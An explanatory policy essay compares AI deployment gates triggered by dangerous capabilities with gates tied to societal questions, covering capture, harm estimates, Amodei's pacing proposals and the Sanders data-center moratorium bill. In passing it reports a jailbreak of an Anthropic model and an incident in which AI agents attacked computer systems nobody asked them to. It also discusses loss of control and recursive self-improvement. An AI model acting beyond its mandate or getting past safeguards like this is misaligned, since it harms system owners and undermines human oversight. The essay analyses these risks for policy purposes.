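# AI deployment gates tied to societal questions or to dangerous capabilities

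## What a deployment gate is and how the two triggers differ

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids releasing an AI system, or building the infrastructure it runs on, until a stated condition is met. Most existing AI gates are triggered by dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Many leading AI companies have agreed to the commitments of a 2024 summit in Seoul, which called on them to publish safety frameworks and name the risks they would not tolerate. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have published their frameworks. A rival proposal would block release until there are answers to societal questions about how AI affects jobs, privacy and the energy supply. Supporters of the two kinds of gate disagree about what should trigger it, and that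 choice affects nearly every other part of the rule.

### The parts of a gate

A deployment gate has six parts. The object is what the gate holds back, which may be a single model, a product built on it, or a building, as in the bill for a moratorium on new data centers. The trigger is the finding or event that closes the gate or keeps it closed. The default determines whether the system waits or goes ahead while the question is undecided. The release condition is what must be true for the gate to open, and the decider is whoever has the authority to say that it is true. The penalty is the punishment for bypassing the gate.

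The penalty for skipping a gate affects whether companies comply. In drug regulation, a company that skips the required tests cannot sell its drug. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, argue that this gives drug makers a strong reason to comply, while rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. On that view, a firm that can afford the fines can pay them and deploy anyway if the gate has no other penalty.

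Two invented gates show the parts at work.

| Part | Biological-weapons gate | Clerical-jobs gate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One new model, before public release | Every new AI system for office work |
| Trigger | Novices with the model get at least 20% further toward making a pathogen than novices with a search engine | Nobody knows what such systems do to clerical employment |
| Default | After the test the model goes on sale, unless the result crosses the line | The systems wait |
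| Release condition | The developer adds safeguards and the model passes a second test | An official finding that the effects are known |
| Decider | A government testing institute | The labor minister |
| Penalty | No sales | No sales |

Suppose a developer submits a model in March and the novices who use it get 40% further. The gate closes for that model only. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and resubmits it in May. The novices now get 5% further, so the gate opens. People can still disagree about whether 20% was the right threshold, or whether the testers tried hard enough to get past the filter, but they are disagreeing about a measured result.

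The clerical-jobs gate is closed from the day the law takes effect, with no finding against any model. Suppose a panel reports a year later that firms using the systems cut clerical hiring by between 3% and 11% over two years. The minister can say the effects are now known. A union can reply that the range is too wide and that two years is too short, and the minister can order another study. Because the condition requires only that the effects be *known*, the gate opens even if they are terrible. Legislators who want it to stay closed in that case have to write a different condition that sets a tolerable level of job loss, which no panel can determine for them.

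Real gates sometimes lack parts. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The gate therefore had an object, a decider and a penalty, but outsiders had to guess at its trigger, and it had no stated release condition. The government lifted the controls a little over two weeks later, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments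 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), so the two sides worked out the release condition after the gate had closed.

### A property of one model, or a question about many

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Newman and colleagues say such thresholds mark "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible." The developer has the model and can test it. The threshold counts as uncrossed until someone produces evidence of the ability, although a cautious rule can shift some of the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did this in its May 2025 version by requiring a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

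No developer can settle a societal question by testing or improving its own product. What happens to clerks, for example, depends on many models, the employers who buy them, and what the clerks do next. The question also stays open until someone declares it answered, so not knowing the answer favors waiting, whereas under a capability threshold, not knowing whether a model has the dangerous capability favors release.

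The contrast is less clear in practice than in theory. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, and point out that other people can alter a model after its developer has finished with it. Further training and the software around a model change what it can do, so the model in use a month later may not be the one that passed the test. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

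A threshold also requires judgment. When Google reported in 2025 that a model was getting close to one of its thresholds, Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that the company alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. The two triggers differ mostly in when the judgment comes. With a threshold, somebody has to decide in advance how much danger is too much, and the test result then largely determines the outcome. With a societal question, the hard decision comes at the end, when a named official must decide whether the completed studies are sufficient while everyone who stands to gain or lose is watching.

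Some proposed gates combine both triggers. A white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, which Newman and colleagues summarize, recommends thresholds in eight categories of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Whether a threshold suits a societal question such as disruption depends on whether anyone can predict disruption by testing a model before people use it. Another proposal, which the emeritus professor Gary Marcus made to Congress in 2023, is for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks of large-scale deployment against its benefits. Such a regulator could hold back a model over bioweapons or over its effect on jobs.

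### What is not a gate

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation, the strictest common form of gate, as a system in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but this requirement gave the government no power to block a release. It was a disclosure duty rather than approval regulation, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model immediately.

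A tax makes release more expensive but leaves the decision to anyone who can pay. A ban has no release condition, and a gate can easily become a ban by accident if nobody can meet its condition. Monitoring after release allows the product out by default, and the regulator then collects reports of harm and acts on them. The FDA does this as well, and can take a drug off the market years after approving it. The order against Fable 5 was likewise a recall at first, and became a gate afterward because the model could not return until the government agreed.

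### Two ways to be wrong

Every gate risks letting through something that should have waited or holding back something that should have gone ahead. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting give a drug example of each mistake. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States, and an FDA epidemiologist later linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. In the other case, critics blamed the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, for over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that this second estimate rested on no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. Such weakness is typical because deaths from the lack of a drug, unlike deaths from taking one, don't leave records and have to be inferred.

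Critics of the FDA use that difference to explain why the agency delays approvals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on the website FDAReview.org, argues that reviewers lean toward delay because the victims of a bad approval are identifiable and appear on television, while the victims of delay seldom learn that a treatment existed. The essay cites Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because so quick an approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The essay concedes that organized AIDS patients were an exception and did put the agency under pressure. Carpenter and Ting make the same point more generally, noting that disease advocacy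 groups care about delay while consumer safety groups care about bad approvals.

This carries over to AI only partly. Delay harms at least the developer, who notices immediately. Anthropic published its objection to the Fable 5 order on the day the letter came, and could point to hundreds of millions of users. But people who would have gained from a model that never came out are as invisible as the untreated patients. Wrongly releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon could be very visible, provided investigators trace the weapon back to the model. With the clerical-jobs gate, wrongful release and wrongful delay are both hard to see, and a minister may never find out about either mistake. Clerks lose work one office at a time and for many reasons besides AI, while the gains that delay postpones are spread thinly over everyone who deals with an office.

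### Workability and capture

One of the two tests for any gate is workability, which means that officials can apply it on time, consistently and with an effect on decisions. A study that arrives when the product is already in wide use comes too late. A gate has no effect if everything eventually passes through it unchanged, however thorough the paperwork.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why the drug gate is workable. The regulator can identify the molecule it regulates and the firms that make it. It knows most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. It can confirm that the tests took place, and it can stop unapproved sales. The biological-weapons gate meets these conditions in part, because there is a model and a test, with the weaknesses already described. The clerical-jobs gate has trouble meeting the first condition, because any general chatbot can draft a letter,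 so "AI systems for office work" could cover nearly all chatbots or very few.

Capture is the other test, and people use the word loosely. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) calls for more rigor. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) limits the term to cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that an opponent could show them to be wrong. They should then give evidence that policy moved away from that and toward the special interest, and that the interested party intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

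Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard will miss some real cases. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US agency that controlled entry into air transport, is probably the closest to a proven case, but even there they find proof of intent and action elusive. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. Evidence that someone has skewed a deployment gate in their favor is therefore not enough to justify removing it.

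A gate can go wrong in four ways. One is that the regulated industry weakens it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In the hypothetical biological-weapons gate, the threshold might rise from 20% to 60% after a series of meetings with developers. The evidence of capture would be the successive drafts, the developers' requests, and an independent reason to think 20% was right. If better tests had meanwhile shown that 20% was harmless, raising the threshold was good regulation, even if developers wanted it.

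Incumbents may instead want the gate to stay demanding because newcomers cannot afford to pass it. The usual evidence of capture, that the rules favor incumbents, is especially weak here. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) modeled an uncaptured regulator facing firms with equal political influence and products of equal quality, and large, established firms still did better. A regulator knows more about a firm that submits often, so it decides sooner, even when the firm's safety record is below average. The first product for a given disease also gets through faster than later, better ones, because organized patients are pressing for any treatment. An AI gate could likewise favor the biggest laboratories without having been captured. Showing capture would require evidence such as a large laboratory lobbying for a test that it knew was useless and that its smaller rivals could not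 afford.

Organized opponents can capture a gate too. Carpenter and Moss write mainly about industry, but they allow that unions or activists may value some outcomes more than the public does and may bend a rule to favor those outcomes. For a gate tied to jobs, the sign of capture would be a third study ordered at a union's urging after the first two had agreed. Capture would be hard to prove, because the union may have a point and because a law that doesn't specify how much uncertainty is acceptable leaves no benchmark for judging whether policy has strayed. Such vague release conditions probably also make capture easier to carry out.

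The remaining route to capture is through the government of the day, whose officials could use the gate to reward friends or punish critics. This stretches Carpenter and Moss's definition, in which the regulator is the one captured. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-release vetting in general, saw this danger in the Fable 5 affair. It argued in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to sell or what had made it safe again, and that such vagueness invites retaliation against companies out of favor. Strong evidence of retaliation would be a rival's model that had the same flaw but stayed on sale, along with a record of why officials treated the two differently. Anthropic says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbreak demonstrated. But Anthropic is the aggrieved party, and the comparison doesn't show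 why officials acted as they did. The Cato Institute also notes that OpenAI delayed one of its models after a reported White House request, but nervousness among officials would explain that request at least as well as vindictiveness.

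## The case for gates triggered by dangerous capabilities

In June 2026, days before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the most capable models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or made. He wants a law requiring a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter a model's deployment if it determined, in light of the tests, that the model presented unacceptable risks. This power would cover only those four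 risks, and the law would include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

Other proposals at the time were weaker. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei thought President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

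In 2023 and 2024, before it wanted a gate, Anthropic favored laws that only made developers disclose their tests, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Amodei says the company learned from its own voluntary policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance effort to items that matter very little and still miss some of the biggest risks. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software. So even on his account, a capability gate makes sense only once a danger is specific enough to test for.

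### Severe harm from an identifiable model

The argument starts from the severity of the harm. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) says it chose the four risks because advanced models could plausibly cause such harm soon, and because the damage would be grave and hard to undo. A regulator can recall a faulty car after the first few accidents, but an engineered epidemic would keep spreading even after the developer withdrew the model that helped start it.

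In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) illustrates loss of control with an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of the case that the harms would be severe consists of forecasts like this one. Supporters of gates reply that this is unavoidable, because a gate is meant to take effect before there is a catastrophe to measure.

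They also argue that a regulator can trace this kind of harm to a particular model, which its developer can retrain, restrict or withhold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that the danger could largely stem from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A gate would then have to govern only a few firms. Anthropic proposes covering only developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

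This argument weakens when several developers have equally capable models, because attackers can use the others if one is blocked. Anthropic's framework would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standard. But it determines coverage by training costs, so it would not cover a small firm that finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually have to replace the one based on costs.

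### From expected harm to a threshold

Someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues start from industries that limit risk itself. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use that way, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and test for those capabilities. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to rationalize a release later. But it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, which is partly why they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

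Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried this with numbers. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

One way to assess a model's danger is to estimate the harm from each type of attack in a world without AI assistance, then estimate how much the model would add. These additions are summed over all types of attack, adjusted for who has access to the model, and compared with a benchmark for unacceptable harm.

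Anterola and colleagues estimate how much more harm cyberattacks would do if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. One type is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a firm's systems and demand payment. The baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The estimate assumes 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The same calculation for phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, uses 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and $10,000 per success, which adds $19.2 billion. Across all ten types of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion to a baseline of $500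 billion.

The benchmark is $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, which treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A bill in the US House, *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same numbers. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives about 1.5%, so the developer's safeguards would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what it would be with the model open to the public. The results depend heavily on how the developer releases the model:

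| Who can use the model | Added harm per year if cybercrime now costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it on the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
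| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Most of these inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion, and they have no source for how much vetting or filtering reduces access. They also ignore AI's help to defenders, and they compare a whole year's losses with a legal limit that applies to a single incident. Their finding that public access exceeds the benchmark holds across their whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but the finding that vetting customers would be enough is much less certain, and they offer it as a target for auditors to check.

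Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, on a fixed computing budget. Under their statistical test, a single success is enough. No model before 2026 had managed one. But the harm calculation doesn't determine this threshold. A model that never completed the attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion a year in harm, about fifty times the benchmark, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other small-scale crime. They accept that the threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and justify it by the jump from no completed attacks to some. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding who should have access to a model than where to set the threshold.

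Numerical thresholds are even harder to set for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks almost never happen, leaving no baseline to multiply. An attack must also succeed at every stage from planning to release, so a model that raises the chance of a workable plan from 50% to 100% can at most double the overall chance of success. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold.

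For automated research, they propose a trigger of AI progress at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. They base this on the companies' own published thresholds, not on expected harm. By this measure, Mythos Preview was at about 2.7 times the trend. They propose no threshold for loss of control. Of Amodei's four risks, then, only cybersecurity has both a harm estimate and a test that covers an entire attack.

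### A narrow power to block

Supporters of capability gates also argue that officials will find a narrow power harder to abuse. Under the version that Anthropic sets out, the agency could act only if one of four things had happened:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
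- The developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

One option would also require the agency to go to court for any remedy, except in emergencies, when it could issue a temporary order that would lapse unless a judge upheld it. An order like the one against Fable 5 would then have needed a stated violation and, soon after it was issued, a judge's approval.

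These limits would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so it would be powerless if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger. Much would therefore depend on the evaluators. Because developers may shop for lenient ones, the framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

The framework is also milder than the comparison with aviation implies. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. Anthropic would require developers to engage an evaluator "regularly," but would not make each release wait for the evaluator's verdict. The agency could fine a developer, block its further models until it corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limit models already in use. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale before anyone acted against it. Anthropic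 presents the framework as a set of options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter version and tighten it later.

### Pacing and gating

By September, Amodei wanted more than a gate. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this would move faster than efforts to make the systems safe. He proposed "pacing," which he defines as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

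In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk.
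3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check each company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

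The speed limit is a form of pacing. Unlike a gate, which stays closed until someone establishes a fact about the model, its waiting period ends on a set date whatever anyone has found. The waiting period also restricts only one use of the model, so the company could sell it to the public in the meantime. The fifth principle, despite its name, is an ordinary capability gate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed training its next model.

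The November plan is harder to defend as narrow. The June plan let the government block only deployment, but the new one would also let it stop training and internal use, and would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the blocking power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than rely on capability thresholds. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of that research by only about two months.

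### What a capability test leaves out

Critics object that a capability test provides little information about what happens when people use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, partly agrees. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that capability thresholds alone "may miss important contextual factors" about use after deployment that would change a system's effect on society. It defends them as better than the alternatives, because compute is a crude proxy for danger and direct estimates of risk are too unreliable. That is a fair reason to prefer capability thresholds to compute or risk thresholds, but it doesn't address the contextual factors they may miss.

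Anterola and colleagues include access in their calculation of harm. In their central estimate, the same model adds $67.9 billion of harm when it is open to everyone and $0.32 billion when only vetted customers can use it. A gate can therefore set conditions on a release instead of simply passing or failing the model. These conditions can address context that the developer controls, such as who gets an account, but not an employer's decision to replace its clerks.

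The other half of the objection is that capability gates ignore harm that is spread thinly over many people. The method can count some of this harm, since about 73% of the harm in the cyber estimate comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crime. But each fraud has a victim and a loss, and investigators can add up the losses. The harm from job losses is harder to add up, because a firm that cuts clerical staff may also lower its prices or hire other workers.

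Supporters reply that such harms have better remedies. For jobs, Amodei proposes closer measurement, wage insurance and similar support, and he thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices from their data centers. The gate is also meant to be only one part of regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability for harm.

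The reply is strongest where money can repair the damage, as it can with a higher electricity bill. It is weaker for jobs, partly because Amodei thinks there is a decent chance of significant and enduring job loss, and fears an economy stuck in a state of extreme growth and extreme inequality that would be "potentially very hard to unstick." If he is right, job loss may be irreversible, which is the reason for gating the other four risks. The remedies he prefers also need legislation, which he says moves far more slowly than AI. Pacing would help a little, and Amodei counts extra time for public deliberation among its benefits, but his plan doesn't make any release wait until the deliberation is over.

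## The case for gates triggered by open questions about society

Under Amodei's plan, companies can keep releasing models while Congress debates what AI will do to society. Some politicians and campaigners want the companies to wait for the outcome. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI's safety, economic effects and energy use. The case for such a gate has four premises: the most likely harms are too diffuse for a capability test to catch, they are hard to reverse once people have adapted, the people affected have a right to decide, and a halt gives legislators a reason to act.

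### Harms that pass every capability test

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version of the bill, blames the lack of federal AI law for AI surveillance of Americans by the immigration agency ICE, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills in communities across the country (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A model could contribute to all three harms and still pass tests for the four risks in Amodei's plan.

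Job loss is even harder to test for. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and still sell it, but it can't remove the model's ability to do clerical work, because that ability is what customers pay for. A perfect safety record might even speed up the loss of clerical jobs by reassuring cautious employers.

People disagree about how likely the harm is. The bill's findings list statements and plans from ten prominent people, nine of them business leaders, and six of the ten entries concern jobs. In one, Amodei told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In another, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The bill dates from March 2026, so readers will be able to check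 Suleyman's prediction by September 2027 at the latest.

Most of these people sell AI or invest in it, and they gain when customers believe that it can replace staff. None of the six entries is a measurement. In July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). That doesn't refute Amodei, whose forecast still had almost four years to run, and a steady unemployment rate can hide a fall in the hiring of young office workers. But "likeliest" remains unproven. Whoever is right about the numbers, a capability test would give no warning of the loss.

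### Adaptation that is hard to undo

Suppose an insurer employs 400 clerks. It installs an AI system, lets 300 of them go, gives up two floors of offices and closes its training program. Three years later, Congress decides the change was a mistake. By then, the clerks have retired or found other work, and the insurer can't process its claims without the system. The insurer will lobby to keep it, and its customers will probably agree. If Congress had made the insurer wait at the start, the insurer would only have missed out on the savings.

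Sanders' office describes the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up." The argument also applies to buildings, because a utility that builds a power plant for a data center still needs someone to pay for it if the data center closes.

Once people have adapted to a technology, reversing its adoption is hard, though not always impossible. The United States phased out leaded gasoline after refiners and carmakers had relied on it for half a century, but doing so took more than two decades. The argument's bigger weakness is that an early decision is easy to make but also easy to get wrong, because Congress would be choosing before anyone had seen how the insurer's system affects clerks. The difficulty of reversal supports waiting only if the wait produces either that knowledge or a decision that doesn't depend on it.

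### The right to decide

Many supporters care more about who makes the decision than about how much is known. Sanders objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make choices that will reshape the economy and democracy. The bill also quotes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter, which asked whether society should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones," and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

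This argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on AI being harmful. Even if economists proved that AI would make the average worker richer, a supporter could reply that nobody had asked the workers. Satisfying this objection therefore takes an authorization, such as a vote or a law, rather than a study. An authorization is also easier to verify, because everyone can tell whether Congress has passed a law, whereas the minister in the clerical-jobs example had to judge whether the effects were known.

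Critics can answer that elected legislators already have the power to restrict AI and have mostly chosen not to use it. People who would gain from AI, such as patients waiting for a treatment, are also affected and have as much right to a say as clerks. The argument from legitimacy makes a good case that companies shouldn't settle the matter alone, but it doesn't establish whether a gate should hold back deployment until the public decides. Supporters need one of the other premises to justify waiting as the default.

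### Leverage over Congress

At present, a company that dislikes regulation benefits whenever Congress fails to act. But under a moratorium, companies can't build until a law passes, so they have a reason to lobby for one, and legislators who want the investment have a reason to negotiate over jobs and privacy. Supporters who reason this way need the halt only to make inaction go against the interests of people with influence, even if the halt itself protects no workers.

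The pressure has to fall on people who can deliver what the sponsors want, and even then it may not lead to a good law. Companies could instead lobby for repeal, or for a weak law with a strong title. Firms that already own large data centers might be content to wait, because a halt would keep new competitors from building and let existing owners charge more for computing power. The sponsors could lose their leverage by accepting a modest law, so they have some reason to hold out. These incentives make the wording of the release condition very important.

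### S. 4214, clause by clause

The bill defines an AI data center as the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. A site qualifies if it is used "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale." It also qualifies if its capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and it has either racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware.

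The definition based on power and equipment doesn't mention AI, so it would include a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The definition based on use has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale." Sponsors may want both because owners could avoid a rule based only on use by calling their buildings something else, or one based only on power by building at 19 megawatts.

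From the day the bill became law, nobody could build or upgrade such a site, even if work had already begun. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If the word includes replacing old chips with new ones, existing data centers would also fall behind.

The halt would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws that ensure three groups of things:

- **Products.** The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity.
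- **Economic gains.** Workers benefit, not just the owners of large technology companies. This includes policies to prevent job displacement by AI and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- **Later data centers.** They don't raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities can approve or reject them, they receive no subsidies, and they create union jobs with strong labor standards.

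The bill is a gate on construction. Companies could still release models after it passed, including models more capable than any on sale now, as long as they trained and ran them in existing data centers. But the condition on products would also require a gate on releases. Congress would have to set up pre-release review, and the reviewers would have to consider both kinds of trigger, since the list includes both the future of humanity and the well-being of working families. The gate on releases would presumably remain after the gate on construction had opened.

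Some of the conditions are much easier to verify than others. An auditor can check whether a data center received a subsidy. It is harder to establish whether the data center raised electric bills, because fuel prices and the weather also affect them. Read literally, the ban on worsening climate change would exclude any data center that draws on a gas-fired power plant. The ambiguity in the condition on jobs matters more. A retraining program might meet the condition if policies to prevent displacement only have to be "in place", but probably no policy would meet it if the policies have to work.

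No official or judge has to resolve any of this, because the bill also requires one of the new laws to expressly terminate the moratorium. The halt therefore continues until Congress votes to end it and the president signs, or Congress overrides a veto. Without this requirement, a builder could argue in court that existing laws met the conditions.

The clause makes the gate easy to administer but weakens the conditions. A later Congress can repeal any statute, so it could end the moratorium in one sentence without doing anything for workers. The three groups of conditions are therefore a public statement of what the sponsors want in exchange for ending the moratorium, and voters could hold legislators to it but courts could not. Congress could also satisfy every condition without ending the moratorium, perhaps because some members wanted a permanent ban, and construction would remain illegal.

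The bill's enforcement is light, with no fines, but the secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The permit condition gives companies that hope to build again a reason to obey.

A separate section of the bill deals with leakage, the movement of a gated activity to places the gate does not reach. It would require the secretary of commerce to ban AI hardware exports to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work. Sanders' office says the purpose is to stop countries from racing to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs.

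The export ban would start on the day of enactment, before the United States had passed the laws that other countries would have to match. It would probably cover nearly every country at first, including allies. It has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed in the United States unless Congress repealed it separately. It could slow only countries that depend on hardware subject to American export law, so a country that makes its own AI chips could keep building.

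Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, 2026. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the bill would protect "long-term economic and social stability", where Sanders' office had referred to the future of humanity. That moves the emphasis further from catastrophe and toward society, although LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the two bills as the same.

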